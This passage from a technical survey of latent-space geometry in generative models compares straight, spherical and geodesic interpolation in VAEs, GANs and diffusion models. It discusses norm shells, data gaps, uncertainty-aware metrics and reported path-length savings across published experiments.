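Averaging two independent codes halves the variance of every coordinate, which reduces the norm to about √256 = 16. Moving a slider far from zero increases the norm. The table shows the typical norm after several such moves and its distance from the norm of an ordinary code.

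| Move | Dimensions | Norm before | Norm after | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of two random codes | 512 | 22.6 | 16.0 | −9.4 |
| One coordinate set to 3 | 512 | 22.6 | 22.8 | +0.2 |
| One coordinate set to 6 | 512 | 22.6 | 23.4 | +1.1 |
| One coordinate displaced by 12 | 512 | 22.6 | 25.6 | +4.2 |
| Midpoint of two random codes | 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| One coordinate set to 3 | 10 | 3.1 | 4.2 | +1.6 |

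In 512 dimensions, a straight interpolation leaves the shell almost at once, and a tenth of the way along its norm is already three standard deviations below the mean. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, made the same calculation for 100 dimensions, where the norm falls from about 10 to 7, and called this drop a "tent-pole" effect. These figures assume independent codes, which are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. If two codes are only 30° apart, as the codes of similar images might be, the midpoint's norm is about one standard deviation below the mean.

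In 512 dimensions, an ordinary slider barely changes a code's norm, and three-quarters of random codes already have at least one coordinate beyond ±3. In 10 dimensions, the same slider setting changes the norm more than interpolation does.

The norm is a poor check on a slider, though, because a slider makes only one coordinate too large. Setting one of 512 coordinates to 6 lengthens the code by about one standard deviation of the norm, but only about one random code in a million has any coordinate that large. Checking the coordinate itself works better. The norm works for interpolation because interpolation makes all the coordinates a little too small, which can't be detected from any single coordinate.

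### Why the densest point is a poor guide

The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin. In 512 dimensions, the density at the midpoint of two random codes is typically more than 10⁵⁵ times the density at either endpoint. It may therefore seem odd to say that a straight path enters an improbable region.

But density is probability per unit of volume, and very little of the volume in 512 dimensions is near the origin. Fewer than one random code in 10²¹ has a norm below 16. In practice, a generator therefore never receives an input as short as the midpoint while training on random codes.

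Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, examined the densest point itself, the mode. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, and Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching, a related method that learns smooth paths from noise to images. Both models start from Gaussian noise. For Stable Diffusion, the natural logarithm of the density at the mode is about −33,900, which by the Gaussian formula is about 18,400 higher than for a typical sample. The mode still produced a failed image in their example.

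Short codes are harmless in some generators. StyleGAN normalises codes in Z, so their length has no effect on its images. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) describes its decoder as less sensitive to changes in a code's length than to other changes. In a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space, a code near the origin is ordinary.

### Spherical interpolation

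White proposed replacing the straight line with an arc. The formula for spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, comes from a 1985 paper by Ken Shoemake on animating rotations:

slerp(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ]·zₐ + [sin(tθ)/sin θ]·z_b,

where θ is the angle between the two codes. For perpendicular codes, the weights are cos(πt/2) and sin(πt/2), whose squares always add up to 1. At the midpoint each weight is 0.71 instead of 0.5, which is enough to keep the norm at 22.6. If the endpoints have different norms, the path changes gradually from one to the other.

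White's evidence was visual. In pairs of interpolations from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, the straight path gave weak images near the centre and the arc between the same endpoints did not. Bodin and colleagues later measured the difference on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took 50 photographs from each of 50 classes and found a noise code for each photograph by running the generation process backwards, which is called inversion. They then interpolated between the codes of 1,250 same-class pairs and used a classifier to check whether the intermediate images still belonged to that class.

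| Method | Images in the right class | FID | Time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 | 0.006 s |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | 0.009 s |
| Norm-aware optimisation | 62.1% | 46.0 | 30 s |
| Bodin and colleagues' method | 67.4% | 38.9 | 0.006 s |

The straight line almost always lost the class that both of its ends shared. Norm-aware optimisation, a 2023 method, searches for a path along which the norms of the codes are as likely as possible. It took several thousand times as long as slerp and did slightly worse.

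#### Which priors an arc suits

*On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) shows that straight interpolation cannot preserve the prior's distribution if the prior has a finite mean, as the Gaussian and other common priors do. An exception is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of two independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as one draw. Slerp exactly preserves a prior that is uniform on a sphere. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023), it preserves a Gaussian prior only in the limit of many dimensions.

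Slerp also relies on the codes being close to Gaussian. In a diffusion model, one can interpolate between partly noised images instead of pure noise. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that these codes are close to Gaussian only if the noise level is high enough.

In a generator that rescales its input, such as StyleGAN with codes in Z, straight interpolation and slerp between codes of equal length produce the same images at different spacing, because rescaling pushes each point of the line out onto the arc. When the endpoints are perpendicular, equal steps along the line become steps along the arc that are twice as large in the middle as at the ends.

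An arc is less useful for a slider. Turning the code towards axis i at constant norm shrinks the other coordinates. With 512 coordinates, turning until coordinate i reaches 12 shrinks the others by about 15%, and 12 is still an extreme value for a single coordinate.

### The right length and the wrong pattern

Bodin and colleagues also showed that a code with a likely norm can still fail. They rescaled random codes for both Stable Diffusion models to the most likely norm and got realistic images. They then tried a code with the same norm whose entries were all equal. It did not produce a realistic image, because a network trained on noise never receives a constant input.

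One proposal is to test whether the entries of a code, taken together, look like draws from the prior. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the entries and that of a Gaussian, and gives the probability p that a sample drawn from the Gaussian would have a gap at least that large. In a trial on inverted codes for 200 photographs, p was usually below 10⁻⁵⁰ when the inversion used few steps, and the codes reproduced their photographs badly. With more steps, p usually rose and the reproductions usually improved.

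Good reconstructions at both ends of a path don't guarantee good images between them. Some codes reproduced their photographs well but failed the test, and interpolations between such codes were often poor. Choosing only codes with an LPIPS reconstruction error below 0.05 and p above 0.001 avoided many of the bad interpolations.

This test is no better than the norm at detecting an extreme slider. Changing one entry out of 512 shifts the cumulative distribution by at most 1/512, or about 0.002, but the test rejects a code at p = 0.001 only if the gap reaches about 0.09.

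#### Combining more than two codes

The method of Bodin and colleagues corrects any weighted sum of codes. If y = Σₖ wₖzₖ and the codes are independent draws from N(0, I), then y follows N(0, βI), where β = Σₖ wₖ². At the midpoint of a straight line, β is ½. For the average of 25 codes, it is 1/25, so in 512 dimensions the norm drops to about 4.5. Dividing y by √β restores the distribution to N(0, I). For a Gaussian with mean μ, the method also adds (1 − α/√β)μ, where α is the sum of the weights.

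When between 3 and 25 codes from the same class were averaged, the plain average gave the right class 0.3% of the time and the corrected average 46.3%. Just rescaling the plain average to the most likely norm reached 44.6%, so most of the gain came from correcting its length.

For two perpendicular codes of equal length, the corrected path follows the same arc as slerp. With equal steps in t, however, more of its frames fall near the endpoints, where the class is easier to recognise. This could explain some of its small lead over slerp in the first table.

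The guarantee also requires independent codes. If the two codes are identical, the straight line stays at that code, but the correction multiplies the midpoint by √2 and gives it a norm of 32. Slerp is safer for closely related codes, such as those of neighbouring video frames.

### Gaps between encoded images

A code can pass every test against the prior and still be far from any encoded image. The prior constrains how codes are distributed, but not which image each code represents. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* gives a transformation that rotates each code about the origin by an angle of sin(π‖z‖), leaving the Gaussian distribution and every norm unchanged. If the decoder undoes the rotation, the resulting VAE scores the same on its training objective, but a straight line now decodes to a different sequence of images.

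White calls the parts of the prior that the trained model does not use "dead zones", and attributes them partly to latent spaces with more dimensions than the data need. Oring, Yakhini and Hel-Or (2020), in *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space*, show how a gap arises even without spare dimensions. They rendered 576 images of a vertical pole and its shadow, changing only the light's direction, through a full circle in azimuth and from 45° to 80° in elevation. Ordinary autoencoders with two and three latent coordinates arranged the codes on crumpled, non-convex surfaces. Codes on the surface decoded to proper shadows, but where a straight line between two codes left the surface, the decoded images were unrealistic.

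Some straight paths unavoidably leave the data. If the training images are lit from every azimuth but never from directly overhead, the light positions form a band with a hole in it. A continuous encoder that keeps different images apart must preserve the hole, so some straight lines between encoded images will cross it. A good decoder might fill the hole with images lit from directly overhead, with very short shadows. These images would be realistic even though they are outside the training data.

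Oring and colleagues add that the VAE's Kullback–Leibler penalty can help or hurt straight paths. When the data fall into separate categories, such as digits, the penalty pulls the clusters together, and straight paths between them can look smooth. When the data vary continuously, as with the direction of a light, the penalty tends to fold the encoded surface tightly into a small space, which makes straight paths more likely to leave the surface.

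#### Decoding and encoding again

Gaps in the encoded data affect sliders as well as interpolations. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) considers replacing one coordinate of a code with a value that coordinate takes elsewhere in the encoded data. Each coordinate then has an ordinary value, but the combination may never have occurred. Checking the slider's range against the data would not detect this.

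The test decodes the code z and encodes the resulting image again, giving h(z) = enc(g(z)). Because a VAE's decoder trains on noisy codes, it learns to ignore small displacements, so encoding its output moves a displaced code back towards the data. The length of the correction u(z) = h(z) − z estimates the distance from z to the encoded data.

The correction at z can be small even when z is far from the data. On a ridge between two clusters, for example, it can be zero because codes on one side move towards one cluster and codes on the other side move towards the other. Leeb and colleagues therefore also look at the corrections around z. If these converge, z is probably near data, but if they spread apart, z may be in a hole.

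In one test, a VAE encoded points from a double helix in two dimensions. A straight line between two codes jumped from one strand to the other and back, while a path that stayed where the corrections converged followed the strands. On 3D-Shapes, a set of rendered scenes with simple objects, a straight path gave blurred, unrealistic shadows halfway along, but the path near the data did not.

In two of the same model's 24 coordinates, the codes formed ten tight clusters, one for each floor colour. The corrections still converged almost everywhere between and around the clusters, and the decoded images there were good. Images decoded from empty latent space may therefore be fine, but there is reason to check them.

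The method can give misleading results because the encoder never trained on unrealistic images and may encode them incorrectly. The encoder and decoder can also be consistent with each other on an image that no person would accept as realistic. Mapping the corrections requires a grid over two coordinates at a time, which is impractical for large latent spaces and misses gaps that lie at an angle to the axes. Most of the tests used synthetic images. Testing a GAN also requires a separately trained encoder.

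A simpler check is the distance from a code to the nearest encoded image. White built a searchable set of codes from 30,000 face photographs that the model had not trained on, and explored the latent space by moving between neighbours and interpolating. Moving between neighbours keeps the path close to known codes, though short interpolations can still cross small gaps.

#### Learning where the encoded data lie

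*Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* treats the encoded data as a surface inside the latent space, possibly with fewer dimensions than the space itself, and criticises Shao and colleagues for ignoring this possibility. If the surface has two dimensions and the latent space has 24, a path has 22 directions in which it can leave the data.

The paper trains a network Π to map a noisy code to the nearest point on the surface. The difference ζ(z) = z − Π(z) is zero on the surface and grows as z moves away from it. To find a path, the algorithm minimises the energy of a chain of codes while requiring ζ to be close to zero at each one. It enforces this with a penalty that increases step by step, so the learned projection doesn't have to be exact.

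The projection separates where a path may go from how long it is. Length can be measured in ordinary latent distance, decoded pixels or another way that suits the task, without changing the surface. The projection also works with any autoencoder and doesn't require the encoder and decoder to agree. But it needs training codes near every part of the surface, and a smooth network may bridge a narrow gap in the data.

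### Adding uncertainty to the metric

In the ring example, the geodesic under JᵀJ cut across the empty middle. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* argues that this will happen regularly, because the usual methods for fitting a smooth function make paths through empty regions short under this metric.

In the test case from Hauberg's paper, the data lie on a circle bent into a space of 1,000 dimensions and are represented by points around a circle in a two-dimensional latent space. The true shortest paths run along the circle. The paper uses kernel ridge regression to fit the generator, which predicts an output from its similarity to nearby examples. With a common choice of kernel, the prediction approaches a constant far from the data. The Jacobian approaches zero there, so movement has almost no length, and geodesics leave the data because these "teleports" make them shorter. If the kernel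 instead makes the prediction continue in a straight line, the metric becomes constant far from the data and geodesics are almost straight.

More data would not solve the problem, because even with unlimited noise-free examples the metric is accurate only near the data. Elsewhere it depends on the assumption of smoothness. Shortest paths stay on the data only if the metric is large away from it, which requires the generator to have steep slopes where no data constrain it. Gaussian process regression avoids this by modelling its uncertainty, and its geodesics did follow the circle. The paper makes the full argument for kernel methods and extends it only partly to neural networks.

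#### The variance term

Arvanitidis and colleagues had already added uncertainty to the metric of a VAE. A VAE's decoder can produce a standard deviation σ(z) for each pixel as well as a mean image μ(z), so that

x = μ(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The Jacobian of x contains the derivatives of μ plus the derivatives of σ multiplied by ε. In the product JᵀJ, the cross terms average to zero because ε does, and the squared noise averages to 1. The expected metric is therefore

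G(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

The first term is the usual pullback metric of the mean image. The second term adds length wherever a step changes the decoder's uncertainty. For images with many pixels, the random metric stays close to this average.

The second term is large where σ changes quickly. Arvanitidis and colleagues describe it as large where the variance is large, but it adds no length where σ is high but constant. In an informal survey, they found that many public VAE implementations fix σ at 1 everywhere, which makes the second term zero.

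Training a network to predict σ isn't enough either. The network learns only from codes near the data, so its predictions elsewhere are extrapolations. In the paper's two-dimensional example, an ordinary network predicted high uncertainty in some empty regions and low uncertainty in others. A geodesic could cross the low-uncertainty regions without adding much to its length.

#### A variance that grows away from the data

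Their solution models the precision, 1/σ², with a radial basis function network, which adds up bumps around fixed centres:

1/σ²(z) = W v(z) + ζ, with vₖ(z) = exp(−λₖ‖z − cₖ‖²).

Here cₖ is the centre of bump k and λₖ sets its width. The weights W are positive, and ζ is now a vector of small positive constants that prevents division by zero. The bumps vanish far from every centre, so the precision falls to ζ and the uncertainty is high.

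The encoder and the mean decoder train first, with σ fixed. The k-means algorithm then groups the encoded training images, and each group's centre becomes the centre of a bump. The width of each bump depends on the average distance from its centre to the codes in its group, multiplied by a constant that the user chooses. Finally, gradient descent fits the weights.

On held-out images of the digits 0 and 1, the new variance raised the average log-likelihood from −68.25 to −50.34. The mean decoder was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the uncertainty estimates and not from better images.

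Between the data and the empty region, σ rises steeply, forming what Arvanitidis and colleagues call a "wall" around the data. Outside the wall, σ levels off at a value that ζ determines, and the second term fades. A path that leaves the data and returns has to cross the wall twice, so its length is at least twice the change in σ. Whether that keeps a geodesic inside the data depends on the length of the route through the data, ζ, and the bump width.

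#### What the experiments found

Arvanitidis and colleagues ran their main numerical test on three sets of handwritten digits, with 1,000 images of each digit. For each set, they trained a VAE and grouped its codes with k-means, once by straight-line distance and once by geodesic distance. They repeated this on ten subsets. They scored the groups against the true digits using the F-measure, where a perfect match is 100%.

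| Digits | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

These large gains show that geodesic distance reflected the digit classes better than straight-line distance did, but not how much of the gain came from the shape of the generator's surface. The variance term gets its centres from the encoded data, so it lengthens paths across the gaps between clusters even if the mean decoder contributes nothing. Testing each term of the metric separately would have separated the two effects.

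The other experiments were mostly visual. Between a 0 and a 1, the images changed more smoothly along the geodesic than along the straight path, where they changed abruptly. The team also fitted two-component mixtures to the codes, one of ordinary Gaussians and one of distributions that use geodesic distance. Some samples from the ordinary mixture fell in regions without training data and gave blurry images, while samples from the geodesic mixture gave good ones.

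The last experiment ran random walks through the latent space of a VAE trained on video frames. Such walks are usually confined to a box to keep them near the data. Without a box, the ordinary walk left the data, while the walk under the new metric stayed within it in the examples shown, which ran up to 5,000 steps. The new metric makes it rare for a walk to leave the data, but not impossible.

### Keeping paths in dense regions

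More recent methods model density explicitly. *Beyond Unimodal Bases* (Brinkmann, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalising flow, an invertible network whose latent space has as many dimensions as the data. Earlier work of this kind gave the latent space a single Gaussian distribution and a constant metric, which makes its geodesics straight lines. If the data form several clusters or crossing surfaces, the flow has to distort them heavily to fit one Gaussian.

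Brinkmann and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians instead. Let Aₖ be the covariance of component k, and let γₖ(z) be the probability that a code at z came from that component. Their metric is

G(z) = P(z)², with P(z) = Σₖ γₖ(z)Aₖ⁻¹.

Where a component is narrow, the entries of Aₖ⁻¹ are large, so moving across it adds a lot of length, while moving along its wide direction adds little. Paths therefore tend to follow elongated groups of data, and the preferred direction changes from one component to the next.

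They tested the method on two wavy strokes that cross in a plane. Training started with 20 possible components and kept two, and the flow distorted the data less than the alternatives did. The flow's path stayed closest to the data for one pair of endpoints, but a single Gaussian did better for the other. They used one random seed and advise reading the results as descriptive. Their measure of closeness also does not penalize a path that doubles back on itself.

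The theoretical aim is for the log density to be concave along a geodesic, so that it never falls below a linear interpolation between its endpoint values. This condition is sensible in two dimensions but too weak in many dimensions, because a straight line between two random codes from N(0, I) satisfies it even as it crosses the nearly empty centre of the shell. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* adds a density term to the path energy, which needs similar care if the density comes from a high-dimensional Gaussian.

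Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that no metric can meet the condition between well-separated clusters, because every continuous path must cross the low-density region between them. They see no compelling reason to expect a metric to give a meaningful route there.

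## How far are straight paths from geodesics in trained models?

Researchers usually compare a straight path with a curved one by reporting the relative saving, (Lₛ − L_c)/Lₛ, where Lₛ is the output length of the straight latent line and L_c is the output length of the shortest curve they found between the same two codes. In a trained model, the measured saving is normally only a lower bound on the true saving, because the search may stop before it reaches the shortest possible curve.

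### Measurements on autoencoders

In 2017, Shao and colleagues began with a surface whose shape they knew, the saddle c = a² − b². They trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on 50,000 points from this surface, with a and b drawn from a standard Gaussian. Between (−3, −3, 0) and (3, −3, 0), the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the straight line through latent space.

These endpoints tend to produce a large gap. On the exact saddle, a path that keeps b at −3 drops from height 0 to −9 and climbs back, and has a length of 19.5. Two straight lines through the centre of the saddle connect the same points with a total length of 8.5. The endpoints also lie at the edge of the data. Only about 6 of the 50,000 training points would be that far from the centre, so the VAE had little to fit there.

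Shao and colleagues trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on real images from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. They printed examples for three pairs of images from each set. In these, the geodesic was shorter than the straight line, but by much less than on the saddle. They gave no average over many pairs. Their paths had only ten steps, so the measured lengths leave out any detour within a step.

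That comparison of lengths is their only direct test of whether latent lines are geodesics. Another test checks for intrinsic curvature using multidimensional scaling, which places points in Euclidean space to match a table of distances. An exact match is impossible if a matrix computed from the table has negative eigenvalues. For 400 faces, the geodesic distances gave negative eigenvalues that were very small compared with the positive ones. This suggests little curvature, though errors in the computed geodesics can also produce negative eigenvalues. The test can't detect a poor choice of coordinates, and the worked example would give no negative eigenvalues.

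They also tested whether distances agree with visible groups of images. The score was 1 minus the share of all squared distances that falls within groups.

| Images | Groups | Geodesic distance | Latent distance | Score if distance ignored the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 4 groups of 100, by hair colour and open or closed mouth | 0.778 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| House numbers | 10 groups of 50, by digit | 0.9025 | 0.9021 | 0.9018 |

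The last column is calculated from the number of pairs in each group. The two distances score almost the same on house numbers, but neither separates the digits, so the similar scores are no evidence that straight lines approximate geodesics. Both scores are also low on faces, where geodesic distance scores about twice as far above chance as straight-line distance.

Shao and colleagues also compared the ordinary average of a group's codes with its geodesic mean, the code with the smallest total squared geodesic distance to the group's images. For each of four groups of faces, the two decoded to nearly the same face, with slight differences in colour. The two averages would coincide if straight lines were constant-speed geodesics, but two averages of a hundred faces can look alike for other reasons. Shao and colleagues cautioned that they had tested one type of network on two sets of images.

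Michelis and Becker measured many more lines in 2021, in a VAE with two latent coordinates trained on the handwritten digits 2, 4, 5 and 7. From each of 1,000 random codes, they took a step of fixed length in the direction in which the output changes fastest, the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. They pointed each step towards the origin to keep it out of regions without training data. They could shorten these lines by 10.2% on average, but the reduction varied widely across the latent space.

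This is a deliberately bad case for straight lines, and Michelis and Becker treat it as an upper bound. It isn't a strict bound, because the direction of fastest change need not be the direction in which a straight line does worst. In the worked example, the output changes equally fast in every direction from a given code, yet the line along z₂ can be shortened and the line along z₁ cannot. The shorter curves their optimiser finds are also not guaranteed to be geodesics, so the true average for the same lines may exceed 10.2%. Their metric includes the decoder's variance term, so some of the saving may come from avoiding uncertain regions.

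### When the geodesic is a cross-fade

Diffusion models needed a different approach, because their noise codes have as many entries as their outputs. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Park, Kwon and colleagues gave the noise space a metric in 2023 by pulling back distances between features inside the network. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the seemingly simpler method of pulling back distances between outputs does not give a useful metric.

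Their argument starts from the pullback metric, under which a latent path is as long as the curve of outputs it produces. No curve between two outputs is shorter than the straight segment. In a VAE, most of that segment lies off the generator's surface, so no latent path can follow all of it. An ideal deterministic diffusion model is bijective, so every possible output comes from exactly one noise code. Some latent path therefore produces the whole segment, and this path is the geodesic. It curves through the noise space, but its outputs are a cross-fade between the two images, and its length is the straight-line distance between those images.

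If the output distance were changed, the shortest path would depend only on the new distance and the two endpoint images. Every ideal bijective generator would still give the same path, whether it was trained on cats or galaxies.

The theorem lets us calculate the gap from published measurements. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1, two text-to-image models that use flow matching. They followed spherical arcs between random noise codes in 20 steps and measured the distance between successive outputs in the compressed space, before decoding to pixels. With ordinary prompts, the average path length was 5.37, which was 4.43 more than the distance between the ends. The ends were therefore about 0.95 apart, and the path was 5.7 times as long as the cross-fade. With unusual prompts, such as a melting chair, it was 6.6 times as long.

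Each step covered a twentieth of the arc and moved the output by 0.26 on average, more than a quarter of the distance between the two ends. Finer steps could only have increased the measured length.

The geodesic scores 82% lower than the straight path on this measure, a far larger reduction than in any of the autoencoders, but it is still the worse path. Saito and Matsubara (2025) note in *Be Tangential to Manifold* that simple interpolation in the compressed space doesn't give coherent transitions.

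*ELROND* (2026) kept the noise fixed and moved the text code of Stable Diffusion XL in a straight line from "Person" to "Old person". It then mapped the resulting images into the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The path in feature space was far from straight. Its main direction accounted for only 34% of the variation, compared with 100% for a straight path. However, a straighter path may not have been available, because changing the text code alone may not produce images whose features lie on the straight line between the endpoints.

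### Metrics based on density and the score

Several groups have replaced the pullback metric with one that favours realistic images. In *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (2025), Yu, Singh and colleagues divide the length of each latent step by the probability density, so steps through probable regions are shorter. They worked in the 16,384-dimensional latent space of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each path began as a great-circle arc, and the optimiser kept the path's points on the sphere.

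They then measured the images with LPIPS. Perceptual path length is the sum of the LPIPS distances between neighbouring frames, and the standard deviation of these distances indicates how uneven the steps are. For pairs of animals and human faces, optimisation increased the perceptual length from 0.874 to 0.960 but halved the standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.016. On the two other sets of images, the paths also became 6 to 10% longer and more even. A geodesic under one measure can therefore be longer under another measure than the arc it started from.

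The same metric can test whether an existing path is a geodesic, because the gradient of the length is zero along a geodesic. Yu and colleagues applied this test to 40 rendered videos, each of a single object with one property changing, such as its position or colour. The gradient was small and grew when they perturbed or smoothed the paths, so they concluded that many of the videos were approximately geodesic. Their interpolations were poor for image pairs with large camera movements, and they suspect that the optimiser was stuck near its starting arc.

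Saito and Matsubara object that density geodesics drift towards the densest regions, where images lose fine detail. They instead use the score, the gradient of the log density, which a diffusion model estimates at every noise level. Their geodesic is the path along which the score changes as little as possible. The score changes quickly in directions that leave the data manifold and slowly in directions along it, so the path tends to run parallel to the manifold.

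On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the perceptual length between pairs of celebrity faces was 1.42 for the straight line, 0.71 for the spherical arc and 0.63 for the geodesic. Most of the improvement over the straight line therefore came from keeping the noise at its usual norm, as the arc does. Across four sets of image pairs, the geodesic was 8 to 41% shorter than the arc, but its steps were more even on only one set.

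The paths may not account for all of this reduction. The methods also reconstructed the endpoint images with different errors, and changing the middle of a path cannot affect its endpoints. Saito and Matsubara also adjusted the text codes, which probably explains the difference at the endpoints and perhaps some of the reduction. In their comparison, Yu and colleagues' density paths were also shorter than the arc, but Yu and colleagues found them longer than the arcs they started from.

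In a separate test, Saito and Matsubara took three consecutive frames from each of 103 video clips, interpolated between the outer two, and compared the result with the real middle frame. Their geodesic came closest on all three sets of clips. On clips of natural scenes, its LPIPS distance from the real frame was 0.318, against 0.487 for the arc and 0.590 for the straight line. The straight line had a lower pixel error than the arc.

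### Small savings and sudden jumps

Even the shortest path can contain a jump. Suppose the data are single numbers from two Gaussian clusters, centred on −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ, and the latent code is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior. Lobashev and colleagues use this case to explain abrupt changes in diffusion models. They prove that as σ approaches zero, the rate at which neighbouring points at 0 are pushed apart at the end of denoising grows without limit.

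In one dimension, the whole generator has a simple form, because it matches the percentiles of the prior with those of the data. Its slope at code 0 is

σ·exp(1/(2σ²)),

which is 3.7 for σ = 0.5, 78 for σ = 0.3 and about 54,000 for σ = 0.2. In the last case, a slider with steps of 0.5 produces the outputs −0.94, 0 and 0.94 in three successive frames. All outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 come from codes within 0.008 of zero.

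With one latent coordinate, there is only one direct route between two codes, so the straight path is the shortest and the saving is zero, but the jump still occurs. A constant-speed geodesic follows the same route but slows down near code 0, so it fills the row with outputs from the gap between the clusters, where there are almost no data.

Lobashev and colleagues found that geodesics were slightly shorter than straight paths in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they also found sharp jumps. They chose three random noise codes, generated 60,000 images from the two-dimensional slice between them, and repeated this with two other sets of codes. They rescaled every code to keep its norm realistic. From the CLIP features of the images, they estimated the Fisher metric, which measures how much a small latent step changes the distribution of outputs.

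The slices divided into regions, called phases by analogy with states of matter. Geodesics were nearly straight within a phase but bent at the boundaries, where the images changed suddenly. Near one boundary, changes of 10⁻⁵ in the slice coordinates switched the image between a mountain and a lion. Magnifying the boundary showed similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales, down to the limit of half-precision arithmetic. Rounding may cause some of this fine pattern, since half-precision numbers near 1 are between 0.0005 and 0.001 apart.

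Average lengths hardly reflect these boundaries:

| Measure of length | Straight path | Their geodesic | Geodesic from pullback of CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 73.6 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Perceptual path length | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| Pixels, in millions | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.74 |

Their geodesic was less than 2% shorter than the straight path in CLIP features and perceptual length, and no shorter in pixels. The CLIP and perceptual differences are smaller than the variation between paths. If two images belong to different phases, any path between them has to cross a boundary, and curving the path can only change where it crosses. The jump at the boundary therefore adds length to both the straight path and the geodesic, so it doesn't show up in the difference between them.

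The last column should also be read with caution, because the optimiser's failure to shorten the path doesn't show that the straight path was already the shortest. An optimiser that minimises CLIP length should shorten the path at least slightly if a shorter one exists. This one produced paths with many turns that were no shorter, which Lobashev and colleagues attribute to noise in the numerical derivatives.

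Jumps also occur in much smaller models. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) traversed entire two-dimensional latent spaces and found mostly smooth changes, with abrupt ones at what appeared to be class boundaries.

The largest step along a path is a better warning of an abrupt change than the path's total length. In the arcs of Liang and colleagues, the largest step averaged 0.53 with ordinary prompts, about twice the mean step, and 0.57 with unusual ones. They interpret the increase as a sign of abrupt transitions. But the rest of the path lengthened proportionally more, so the largest step's share of the total fell from 9.9% to 9.1%. Decoding extra codes inside the largest step would help show whether it is a jump. If it is, halving the latent spacing will leave one of the two new steps almost as large as the original.

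### Why the results differ

Much of the spread in the results comes from differences in what the experiments measured. For the diffusion models in this table, the baseline is a path that keeps the noise near its usual norm.

| Experiment | Dimensions the path could use | Measure of length | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, saddle | 2 | distance in the data space | about 35% |
| Shao and colleagues, faces and house numbers | 32 | pixels | small, no average |
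| Michelis and Becker, digits | 2 | pixels and decoder uncertainty | 10.2% |
| Lobashev and colleagues | 2, a slice of the noise space | CLIP features | 1.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, animals and faces | 16,384 | LPIPS, on a path chosen by density | −10% |
| Saito and Matsubara, faces | 16,384 | LPIPS, on a path chosen by the score | 10% |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary prompts | all noise entries | distance between compressed images | 82%, by a cross-fade |

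Even within one model, the saving depends on the distance between the endpoints. In the worked example, it is 10% over the quarter circle, 2.6% over half that arc and 0.6% over a quarter of it. Halving a short path in a smooth model generally cuts the relative saving to about a quarter, because the metric changes less along the path. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the path. Part of the contrast between the saddle and the faces arises because the points on the saddle were chosen to be far apart.

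A latent space with more dimensions offers more possible shortcuts, but they are harder to find. Lobashev and colleagues restricted their curves to a two-dimensional slice, which rules out the cross-fade possible in the full noise space. Their reductions of under 2% are therefore compatible with the 82% from the arcs of Liang and colleagues. None of these experiments varied only the number of latent dimensions, so they can't establish how much that number matters in an autoencoder.

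Architecture alone can affect how far straight lines are from geodesics. Michelis and Becker trained two VAEs on the same digits, one with 16 times as many parameters as the other, and compared lines between the same 20 pairs of images. The amount by which a curve could shorten the path between a given pair was often very different in the two models. They recommend comparing models only on pairs where this reduction is similar in both, so that a line close to the geodesic in one model isn't compared with a line far from it in the other.

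In some latent spaces, straight paths are almost as short as optimised ones under a distance suited to the data. *Learning a Latent Pulse Shape Interface for Photoinjector Laser Systems* (2026) trained an autoencoder on laser pulse shapes and used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far intensity has to move to turn one pulse into another. Optimised paths were consistently shorter than straight ones, but the gain was too small to justify the computation.

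The choice of output distance can change the geodesic's route as well as how much it improves on the straight path. When Michelis and Becker measured distance by a classifier's digit probabilities instead of pixels, the path between two digits passed through fewer other digits. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* compared four geometries in StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. The straight path and the paths based on pixels and ordinary classifier features each had visible faults, while the path based on features from a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes gave a smoother transition.

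Two reasonable measures of image difference can be almost uncorrelated. Karczewski and colleagues proposed a distance based on the distribution of clean images that could have produced a noisy one. Its geodesics add noise to the first image until its specific details disappear, then remove noise to form the second. Across 200 pairs of photographs, the lengths of these geodesics had a correlation of about −0.07 with LPIPS and 0.53 with SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

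## Does one direction do the same thing everywhere in a latent space?

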